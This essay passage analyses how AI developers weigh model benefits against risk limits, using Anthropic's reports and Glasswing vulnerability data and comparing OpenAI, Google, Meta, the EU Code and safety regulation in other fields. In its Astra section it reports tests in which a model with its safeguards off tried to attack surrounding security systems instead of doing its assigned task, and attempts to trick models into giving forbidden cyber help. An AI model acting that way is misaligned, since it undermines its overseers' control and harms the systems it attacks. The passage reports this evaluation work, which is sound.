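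If the company's existence counts as a benefit, the harm its existence causes should count too. Anthropic recognises that it may help less careful developers by showing them what is possible, attracting investment to the industry and building models that others can copy. It could not decide whether speeding up AI in this way raises or lowers risk overall. A faster pace leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic therefore rests its determination on company-wide benefits, but mentions what may be the largest company-wide harm only as a caveat.

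Anthropic has made much the same case to investors. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company presented its share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. The company also told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures.

### Whether defence counts as a benefit or a mitigation

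The February report, which came out before Project Glasswing, does not list defenders' work on other people's software among the benefits, but it does list some of Anthropic's own protections. Anthropic includes its Constitutional Classifiers both among the mitigations that lower the risk from its models and among the benefits, because it published the method. Both entries are legitimate if the first covers harm from Anthropic's models and the second covers harm from other companies' models.

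Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* supports its rating for sabotage and other misaligned behaviour with eight numbered claims. Its case for benefits is looser, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises it as a list that includes the handling of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, support for some safety laws, robust safeguards, openness about risks and work on "beneficial deployments". Anthropic again concluded that continuing to develop AI passed the cost-benefit test. According to Benzinga, the company added that the balance could shift as its systems become more capable.

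Anthropic therefore counts Project Glasswing as a benefit, although it is unclear whether it is counting the repairs themselves or the good example it set by delaying a release. As ai.rud.is points out, hacking by the company's users is not one of the four risks that Anthropic rates in the report. The report has no chapter or threshold for it, even though cyber incidents and abilities influenced many other parts of the report. In the invented example, this comes close to counting the 12 units that defenders prevent without formally counting the 30 that attackers add, and a determination on cybersecurity would need both.

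Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* gives more specific examples of benefits. In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws before attackers could exploit them. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a job that used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, dashboards that Claude built from clinic registers showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. They also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present.

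These examples are better evidence than a discount, because someone saved time or learned something useful. But the report's foreword does not compare the clinics with similar clinics that lacked the dashboards, or show how many patients recovered because of them. Another company's model might have built the dashboards just as well. The 33,000 flaws are counted as a benefit here, so anyone who also uses them to lower an estimate of the harm from attackers would count them twice.

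### Objections to Anthropic's determination

Because the benefits are mostly unmeasured, Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on its judgement that the risks are low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, along with some unpublished material. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk, and raised significant problems with the rigour of the argument (METR, 2026). The risk may still have been low, but Anthropic had not established one of the risk estimates it weighed against the benefits.

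Another of the February ratings rested on a mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers were switched off for all the outside contractors who gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges without them, and the same setting stopped the company from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the discovery still led the company to revise its February verdict. It had weighed the benefits against a risk it believed its classifiers were controlling, without knowing that they were off for these contractors.

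Anthropic does estimate some of the harm. According to Mowshowitz, its August report gives each well-resourced group a 1 to 10% chance of trying to develop a biological weapon much worse than COVID-19, each attempt a 1 to 10% chance of success, and each resulting weapon a 5 to 20% chance per decade of being used or accidentally released. Multiplying these ranges for ten such groups gives a risk of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which Mowshowitz quotes as Anthropic's low and high estimates. Mowshowitz considers both estimates too low even without AI.

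Even on these rough numbers, the benefits might have to be large. Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If that damage is $300 billion, the high estimate of 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, would mean $60 billion. A release that raised this risk by a tenth would then need $6 billion of benefits a year to offset it, and ten times as much if the event were ten times worse than COVID-19, as Anthropic thinks new weapons could be. Mowshowitz's summary lists no benefits that a reader could compare with these sums.

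Mowshowitz sees some merit in both sides of the argument, but he also objects that Anthropic "cannot be objective" about whether its own work is worthwhile. The company has a financial interest in the answer. The day before Anthropic sold shares, critics published the MisAnthropic Statement, which objected to the risks the company was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, and that their own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement.

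Some Anthropic researchers think the long-term danger is very large. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September, warning that the developers of the most advanced systems sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity before 2030 or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with the warning. Their view is consistent with a low risk rating for today's models, but it matters for a cost-benefit test of "development and deployment to date" because today's development also brings more dangerous models closer.

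Anthropic answers doubts about its objectivity partly through its review procedures. At least 200 employees see each final report without redactions, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review. In a full review under the policy, outsiders may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information. This arrangement is stronger than the one for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), whose METR reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report. The company could veto publication of that review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even a full review may concentrate on harm, because the policy asks reviewers whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks and how to reduce them further, but does not specifically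 ask them to check the benefits.

### Meta's two frameworks

Meta has moved in roughly the opposite direction. Its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 said the company would consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release advanced AI. But the framework's rules were mainly about risk. Meta would stop developing a model whose risk it judged critical, and would not release one whose risk was high until it had reduced that risk to moderate. The framework did not explain how large a benefit would have to be to change one of these decisions.

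Version 2, published in 2026, gives benefits a more limited role. While planning a model, Meta lists the benefits it expects, but it bases its release decision on residual risk. A large benefit can therefore be a reason to start a project or to spend more on making it safe, but not to release a model whose residual risk is too high. In the invented example, Meta's final decision would depend only on whether 18 extra units of harm were acceptable.

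Under the Meta approach, a company doesn't have to measure benefits at the moment when it most wants to release its product. But someone still has to make a value judgement about how much residual risk is acceptable, and a company that expects great benefits may accept more. A further question is whether some risk limits should hold regardless of the benefits.

### How makers of medical devices use benefits

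Medicine has a more developed version of the claim that benefits can offset harm. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, a device's benefits can justify a risk, such as the risk of an overdose from a pump that delivers painkillers into a patient's vein. But the standard restricts when the maker can appeal to those benefits.

1. The maker sets criteria for acceptable risk in its plan. It lists the ways the pump could hurt someone, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
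2. It reduces any risk that is too high. It first tries to remove the danger through design, for instance by making the pump unable to run above a certain speed. Then it considers protective measures such as alarms, and after those, warnings and training.
3. It compares the remaining risk with its criteria. If the risk is acceptable, this part of the standard does not require an argument about benefits.
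4. If the risk is still too high and the maker cannot practicably reduce it further, it may gather data and published studies to find out whether the medical benefits of the pump's intended use outweigh the risk.
5. If the evidence does not show that they do, the risk remains unacceptable. The maker can redesign the pump or restrict what it is for, and then assess it again.

The maker must also check whether its protections have created new dangers, judge all the remaining risks together, and keep collecting information once hospitals are using the pump.

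This order stops a maker from using benefits as an excuse for leaving out an alarm. Suppose an AI developer's limit on the increase in harm is 5 units, and it could practicably cut the increase from 18 units to 8. Under the medical procedure, it would have to make that cut first, and could then cite the model's benefits only to justify the remaining 8. A simple cost-benefit test would let it release the model with all 18, because the benefits, at 40 units, are greater.

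On paper, Anthropic's policy follows a similar order, since the company makes its determination after applying mitigations and assessing the remaining risk. But ISO 14971 defines benefits as effects on people's health, patient care or public health, so a pump maker cannot defend an overdose risk by saying that sales keep it in business and that it publishes excellent safety research. Anthropic's February determination relies on roughly this kind of argument.

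Anthropic could reply that regulators already set rules for every pump maker, whereas an AI company may be able to make its competitors safer by developing methods they can copy or by persuading governments to act. Its survival could then prevent harm in a way that a pump maker's does not. That is a reason to count this effect, but Anthropic would still have to show that other developers adopted its methods and would not have done so if it had released fewer models or released them later.

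### Why drug regulators require measured benefits

Drug regulation is stricter about evidence. Since 1962, American law has required a drug's maker to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works. Researchers typically compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a placebo or an existing treatment, so the difference between the groups measures what the drug adds. The Food and Drug Administration, rather than the company, then decides whether the benefits are sufficient. It considers how serious the illness is, what other treatments exist, how much the drug helped and how well doctors can manage its risks.

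Measurement can show that a plausible benefit doesn't exist. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats associated with sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Counts of software flaws or of scientists using a tool have the same limitation, because they measure something that ought to lead to a benefit rather than the benefit itself.

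Measured benefits can justify approving a drug despite its known dangers. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, yet the Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy. Patients could get it only through a programme designed to keep it away from anyone it was likely to harm. The programme registered doctors and pharmacies, and required women who could become pregnant to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

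A general-purpose AI model is harder to assess than a drug, because people use it for thousands of tasks and no trial could cover them all. A trial also couldn't show how often a model leads to a catastrophe. A developer could still measure the model's main claimed benefits by giving some hospitals, laboratories or security teams access before others and comparing the results of the two groups. It could also ask an independent body to judge whether those results justify the risk. The medical comparison is less helpful when the people who benefit from a model are not the people it harms. A patient who takes a dangerous drug usually hopes to gain from it, while the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model.

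## The case that some limits hold whatever the benefits

One way to protect people who bear a model's risks without using it is to set a fixed limit on how much risk a developer may create, however much good the model does. On this view, benefits matter only once a release meets that limit, when the developer decides whether the release is worth making.

Much of the industry has accepted in principle that some limits hold whatever the benefits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

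### Why hardening can count and benefits cannot

In the invented example, the release stays within a limit of 110 units of harm a year if defenders prevent 35 units, but not if they prevent only 12. Hardening can help meet the limit because it reduces the harm being limited. A cure for a disease cannot, because it does nothing to reduce the damage from cyberattacks.

The developer has to show that the hardening will happen. If it hopes that defenders will prevent 35 units of harm but has evidence for only 12, it must use 12, and the release fails. Repairs that owners install in the second year also don't help keep the first year's harm within the limit. Without these conditions, an optimistic forecast would let a dangerous release through as easily as a large benefit would.

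The main reason to set some limits regardless of benefits is that a cost-benefit test allows any level of risk if the expected benefits are large enough. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, which is 10,000 expected deaths. It would pass the test if medical research done with the model would save 11,000 lives. With a 10% chance of disaster, it would still pass if the research saved 110,000 lives. People who expect AI to transform medicine and the economy can always point to enormous benefits, so for them the test would rule out very little.

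A limit fixed in advance also restrains a company that has a financial interest in finding that the benefits justify the harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that a company without an explicit limit still sets one implicitly when it chooses its protections, but that outsiders find an implicit limit hard to criticise. If the company has published its limit, outsiders can at least see when the limit is relaxed.

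Supporters of limits still have to decide which harm to limit. If total harm is already too high, a limit on it could block a release even though it reduced harm. For example, a release that cut yearly harm from 120 units to 115 would fail a limit of 110. A limit on the harm people do with the model avoids this problem but leaves out some of the defenders' work. In the earlier example that split the defenders' work, people did 23 units of harm with the model, while total harm rose by 18. Under a limit of 20, the release passes if the developer may count all 12 units that defenders prevented, but fails if the developer may count only the 7 from attacks that the release made possible. The stricter count fits the purpose of a limit better, because preventing the other 5 units does not help the people whom the release endangers.

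### The three regions of British safety regulation

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has used a limit of this kind for decades. It developed a model that includes it for nuclear power stations in 1988 and set out a general version in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The model has three regions, with approximate boundaries based on a person's chance of dying from the activity in a year.

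| Region | Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do | Role of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop | None, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the other two regions | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable | Can justify the risk that remains |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Keep the risk low | Little need to argue from them |

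The Executive bases the upper boundary on equity, the principle that everyone is entitled to a certain level of protection. Below that boundary, costs and benefits matter more. This is stricter than ISO 14971, the medical device standard, under which benefits can sometimes justify a risk that exceeds the maker's own criteria.

In the middle region, "reasonably practicable" sets a demanding test that dates from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. An operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose 100 people live near a plant, each with a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000, and a new valve would halve that risk for 20 years. The valve would prevent 0.05 expected deaths. In 2001 the Executive valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the valve would be worth £50,000. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times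 that value, the operator would have to fit any valve costing up to £150,000. It could not refuse by pointing to the jobs the plant provides, because the test compares the valve's cost with the risk it removes.

Under its guideline for disasters, the Executive also considers the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Anthropic's high estimate for the misuse of new biological weapons is 1 in 50 per decade, or roughly 1 in 500 a year. That figure covers the whole danger from ten well-resourced groups, not the risk of any one release. But a release that raised it by a tenth would add 1 in 5,000 a year, which is the British limit for an accident killing 50 people, and a new biological weapon could kill millions. On Anthropic's low estimate, the same release would add only about 1 in 2 million a year. The estimates are so far apart that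 a numerical limit could not settle the decision without better evidence.

### OpenAI's standard and the release of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models with dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or improving AI itself. A model rated "High" would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and one rated "Critical" could open an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI calls harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It promises not to release a model at either level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. A Critical model also needs sufficient safeguards during development.

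OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI lists four things for the group to consider, which are how capable the model is, how it could lead to severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create. It does not list benefits. But the group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and is responsible for accepting any residual risk. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI does not specify which reasons may count at that stage, so benefits could still influence the outcome.

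The list also leaves out the defences of the systems an attacker would target. To show that malicious users can't cause severe harm, OpenAI can argue that the model will not help them, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. OpenAI's guidelines for High models do include contributing to better cyberdefence, but in addition to the required safeguards.

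Hardening could still matter indirectly, because OpenAI defines Critical cyber ability partly by whether a model can break into many "hardened real-world critical systems". A model might no longer count as Critical if it could not devise new kinds of attack and defenders had repaired those systems until it could not break into them, though defenders would have to achieve a great deal to get that far.

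On 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released GPT-6 Astra later that month, with tighter limits on who could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

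The published evidence is mainly about safeguards. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult assigned task. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Classifiers and monitoring add further protection. OpenAI called helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach", but it did not estimate how much their repairs would lower the risk, and it warned that Astra's safeguards would obstruct some legitimate defensive work. So OpenAI's public case for meeting its limit did not rely on either the hardening claim or the offset claim.

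It is much harder to tell whether Astra met a fixed limit. In 2025 OpenAI said that it would halt development of a Critical cyber model until it had specified what Critical safeguards must achieve. It also expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. When Astra reached it, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had set stricter requirements for Astra and paused some of its training, but it continued smaller-scale work. It also gave no refusal rate below which it would have held the model back. The 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse may be harmless if the other layers catch nearly all of them, but OpenAI has not published the share they must catch.

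### Google's framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is more open to benefits. Google applies its main rules when a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protections. Before releasing a model that could be misused to cause such harm, Google must judge that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. It must also protect the model's weights against theft.

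Google explicitly considers benefits in its rules on protecting model weights from theft. It recommends a level of security for each dangerous ability, but may accept less if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The model must still meet the other requirement, a separate test of residual risk. Google also wants all its protections to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation", so benefits could influence what it considers acceptable even for a model whose weights stay private.

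Google considers outside defences when deciding how much security the weights need. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it argues that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because defenders could respond to a theft with automated cyber-defence. For biological and chemical weapons, it warns that a leak could be highly damaging because some defences are difficult to build. Treating the two fields differently is reasonable. But Google relies on the "potential" for automated defence, whereas under a strict limit the developer could count only defences that it could show would be in place.

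### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest in structure to the fixed-limit view. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For each serious risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do, and explain how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its protections fail. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding protections and reassessing the model, or restricting or withdrawing it.

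None of these steps involves weighing benefits against risk. Outside defences can count as safety measures, since the Code's examples include offering other people tools to reduce the risks that the model creates. A developer could therefore count a tool that it gives software maintainers for finding flaws. The developer would still have to justify its conclusion that the remaining risk was acceptable.

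The Code leaves the limit to each signatory, which proposes its own tiers. A company that expects great benefits might choose more permissive ones. The EU's AI Office can examine the company's reasoning, but it has no equivalent of the British limit of 1 in 10,000 to compare it with.

### Limits without numbers

Critics of fixed limits can fairly object that AI companies rarely have them. Stelling and colleagues, working with the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, taken largely from established practice in industries like aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%.

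Scores for defining a risk limit were lower still. Meta scored highest with 22%, then OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated both the severity and the probability of harm it would refuse to accept. xAI named a severity of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI defined severe harm but gave no acceptable probability. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

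The review assessed written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its score suggests. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also revised their frameworks since the review, but its findings about OpenAI concern the version OpenAI cited when it released Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls even the standard for High models "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

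Companies have some excuse for this. A nuclear engineer can use records of thousands of pumps to estimate how often one fails, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before frontier training continues. It also acknowledges that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

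Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggested a practical compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set limits on what a model can do without stronger safeguards, and then rely mainly on those limits, which are easier to measure. The figure might be rough, but outsiders could ask why a particular ability or refusal rate was consistent with it.

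The lack of numbers is not a good reason to prefer the offset claim, because a developer making that claim needs the same uncertain estimate of harm and an estimate of the benefits as well. The objection does show that a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" is not yet a fixed limit. If nobody has said how much risk is too much, a company can accept more risk for an especially useful model without appearing to break its rule.

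### The cost of waiting

A fixed limit can also lead to a foolish decision in a close case. A limit of 110 units would block a release that raised yearly harm from 100 units to 111, even if the model's other benefits were worth 400 units a year. For each year of delay, people would lose 400 units of benefit to avoid 11 units of harm.

Stronger protections are also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing the systems in which the company trains its models. It estimates that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work.

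Supporters can reply that a limit usually delays a release rather than preventing it. OpenAI first warned on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and released it the following month with stronger safeguards. The developer in the close case needs to remove only one unit of harm, which may take a few weeks. The objection is strongest when no feasible safeguard would be enough. The British model allows for exceptional reasons, but a limit would hardly constrain a company that could declare its own exceptions.

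Benefits can also influence how high society sets a limit, but supporters reject raising it for a particular model because that model looks especially valuable. They can still consider some downsides of delay. If waiting would leave flaws unfixed when a rival releases a similar model, the resulting attacks are harm, and a developer can count them when it compares its options. Slower medical research is a lost benefit, so it cannot help a release meet the limit.

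### Developers outside the limit

A careful developer may delay a model, forgoing its benefits in the meantime, and find that a competitor releases a similar one anyway. This is partly why Anthropic gave up its promise to meet an absolute standard of risk. Google warns that its protections would effectively reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provided similar ones.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The last condition is weak by itself, because if the competitor's model refused half of all dangerous requests, a model that refused 51% might satisfy it. The main protection therefore has to come from the condition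 on overall risk, which becomes easier to meet as other companies' models become more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk relative to one another, they could all weaken their standards.

A limit adopted by only one developer still has some value, because it restricts the danger that developer adds. It keeps a uniquely dangerous model private even if the developer's competitors have made no such commitment. Once several companies have similar models, however, keeping one private may prevent little harm, and only a rule that binds them all can control the total danger.

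The British model has that advantage because the regulator sets the boundaries and every operator must answer to it. AI law has not yet gone that far. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. The fines could make developers keep their promises, but they also give developers a reason to avoid making precise ones.

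## Do discovered flaws become fewer successful attacks?

A developer that counts defenders' work towards a risk limit has to show that the work prevents attacks. Developers mostly publish the number of flaws defenders have found. But a discovery protects nobody until someone has confirmed and reported the flaw, maintainers have released a fix, and the owners of affected machines have installed it. Even then, the fix prevents an attack only if one would otherwise have succeeded.

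Some of the benefit disappears at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders confirm 1,000 flaws. Maintainers repair 60% of them, and owners install the repairs on 70% of machines in time. Attackers would have used 5% of the flaws, and half the time they would have had no other way in. The result is

> 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 10.5

The defenders' work has given about as much protection as completely closing 10 or 11 flaws that attackers were going to use and could not replace. Finding 2,000 flaws would double this protection only if the other figures stayed the same. The share repaired might well fall, because the same maintainers would have twice as many reports to handle.

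### How many flaws maintainers have repaired

By June 2026, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said the new bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the company's October figures. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical.

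The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The figure counts verified flaws, whether or not the partners have repaired them. The count also can't support Daniela Amodei's statement that defenders found serious flaws before attackers could exploit them, because a company that finds a flaw in its own code often can't tell whether an attacker found it first.

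Outsiders can follow the repairs only in open-source software, for which Anthropic publishes a dashboard. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, an analysis for the German site KIberblick, that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without the repairs appearing on the dashboard. The dashboard's figures for 2 November 2026 cover the first half of the chain from discovered flaws to fewer successful attacks.

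| Step | What Anthropic counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Possible flaws that its models have suggested | 37,966 |
| Checked | Suggestions that outside security firms have reviewed | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed suggestions that proved valid | 6,009 |
| Reported | Findings sent to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Repaired | Findings for which a patch appeared after the report | 629 |
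| Installed | No count | – |
| Attack prevented | No count | – |

A row does not necessarily count only findings from the row above. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), maintainers who asked for bulk reports had received nearly 5,000 that nobody had verified. The reported findings may therefore include many that the outside firms never checked.

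Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the reported findings. In May the share was 6%, or 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had then disclosed, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Reports roughly tripled in five months, while repairs rose more than sixfold. The 12% probably understates the share that maintainers will eventually repair, since many of the reports were recent. Anthropic could correct for this by showing what share of each month's reports maintainers had repaired after 30, 60 and 90 days.

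*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much gloomier. It counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in VulnCheck's September update, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the meantime. Cornelißen explains that VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of individual findings, whereas the dashboard includes every finding for which a patch has appeared, even if the maintainers never replied to the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities.

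The higher figure better estimates how many flaws maintainers have fixed, but it may overstate Anthropic's contribution. Anthropic counts a flaw as "patched upstream" if a patch landed after it sent the report, so the figure can include fixes that maintainers would have made anyway. By either figure, most of the reported flaws were still unfixed.

### Whether the confirmed flaws matter

Outside reviewers accepted 94.2% of the findings they checked. This rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix, so it measures how often the model was right about the code rather than how often its reports were useful. In a smaller check of an early version of Anthropic's scanning service, testers examined 97 findings the scanner had rated high or critical. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that 85 met the company's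 standard for disclosure, 11 duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong.

Maintainers often rate the flaws as less serious than the model does. Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos Preview had supposedly confirmed, and was left with one, of low severity. Of 34 later reports that curl published, its developers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Researchers have examined curl's code unusually closely, so other projects may have more serious flaws left to find. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, particularly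 when they included a working exploit.

People can't check possible flaws as quickly as models find them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company's staff and reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, which sends reports straight to maintainers who sign up. Maintainers learn about real flaws sooner, but they have to do the checking themselves. Anthropic recommends the service only to teams that can already keep up with its verified reports.

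Cornelißen's own group, by contrast, checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have repaired 80% of its 120 findings. The group works with only 15 projects, so the comparison with Anthropic isn't a fair test of the two methods, but it suggests that fewer and better reports can lead to a higher repair rate. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new programme for infrastructure and open-source software in October, it conceded that despite Glasswing's discoveries, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

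### When the finder can also make the repair

When the organisation that finds a flaw also maintains the software, it can fix the flaw without waiting for an outside maintainer to read a report. Mozilla did this when it repaired 271 Firefox flaws with the help of Mythos Preview. Its engineers already knew the code and could judge which findings mattered. *The Oracle's Gambit* notes that Mozilla made the repairs before the model's public release, so attackers could not have used the public release to find these flaws before they were fixed.

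The 271 flaws are good evidence that defenders can repair flaws quickly after discovering them. Mozilla's figure counts only the flaws it fixed, so it doesn't provide a success rate to compare with the 12% in open-source projects. It is also weak evidence about prevented attacks. To take over a computer through a browser, an attacker often needs one flaw to run code inside the browser and another to escape the sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the machine. Repairing one flaw may break this chain, but the attacker may easily find another to use instead.

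Mozilla could check whether attackers are caught using fewer previously unknown Firefox flaws, but the yearly count is small. If investigators catch attackers using two in an average year, about 14% of years would have none by chance, even if the repairs had changed nothing. Mozilla would need several years of low counts, or similar results from other browsers, before it could credit the repairs with a decline.

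Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" could be a badly chosen setting as well as a flaw in code, so the figure isn't comparable with Mozilla's. It does support the idea that organisations act faster on findings about systems they control. That is encouraging for large companies, but less so for a hospital that runs other people's software.

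### How long machines stay exposed

A patch to an open-source project protects customers only after the project releases a new version, companies that build the code into their products update those products, and customers install the updates. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, which organisations had every reason to repair first. Organisations still took about 55 days to repair half of them after patches became available, and about 8% remained open after a year.

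Attackers are much quicker. Google's security firm Mandiant found in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. *The Oracle's Gambit* says turning a patch into a working exploit takes hours.

A rough calculation shows how much each of these changes matters. Suppose the share of unpatched machines halves every 55 days, and attackers strike at a steady rate once they have an exploit. The exposure is then the same as leaving every machine unpatched for the following number of days.

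| First attack after the patch | Time to patch half the machines | Equivalent days with every machine open |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 55 days | 36 |
| 5 days | 55 days | 75 |
| Same day | 55 days | 79 |
| Same day | 28 days | 40 |

Exposure roughly doubled when the time attackers take to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days to five. Cutting it further to a few hours adds little, because most machines are still unpatched on the fifth day. So AI that writes exploits faster may do less additional damage at this step than the headlines suggest, although it may also let many more people carry out attacks. Defenders now have the most to gain from installing patches faster. The curve used here leaves only 1% of machines unpatched after a year, but in reality more machines stay unpatched for that long, so slow owners matter even more than the table shows.

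Models can help by writing patches. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this, and Anthropic includes a proposed patch with its reports where it can. These patches still need checking, since The Hacker News cites evidence from the security firms 1Password and Veracode that AI-written patches can introduce new risks.

Mandiant's study also gives some support for searching harder for flaws. Of the 138 exploited flaws in the study that were disclosed in 2023, attackers had used 97 before a patch existed. Installing patches faster can't prevent the first attacks on such flaws, but finding the flaws earlier could.

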